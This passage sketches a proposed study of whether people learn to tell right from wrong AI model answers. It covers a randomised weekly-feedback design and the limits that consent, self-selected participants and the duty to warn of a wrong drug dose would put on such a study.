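To test whether people learn, the researchers could tell a random half of the participants each week which of the answers they received had been wrong. If feedback only changed people's overall trust, this group would accept either more or fewer answers than the other half, whether the answers were right or wrong. If feedback helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, they would reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones.

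Consent would limit what such a study could cover. People who let researchers record their searches may be less concerned about privacy or more careful than others, and many would leave out questions about their health or money. The researchers also couldn't wait to see what happened after every error, because if they found that an assistant had given someone the wrong dose of a drug, they would have to warn that person at once, whichever group they were in.
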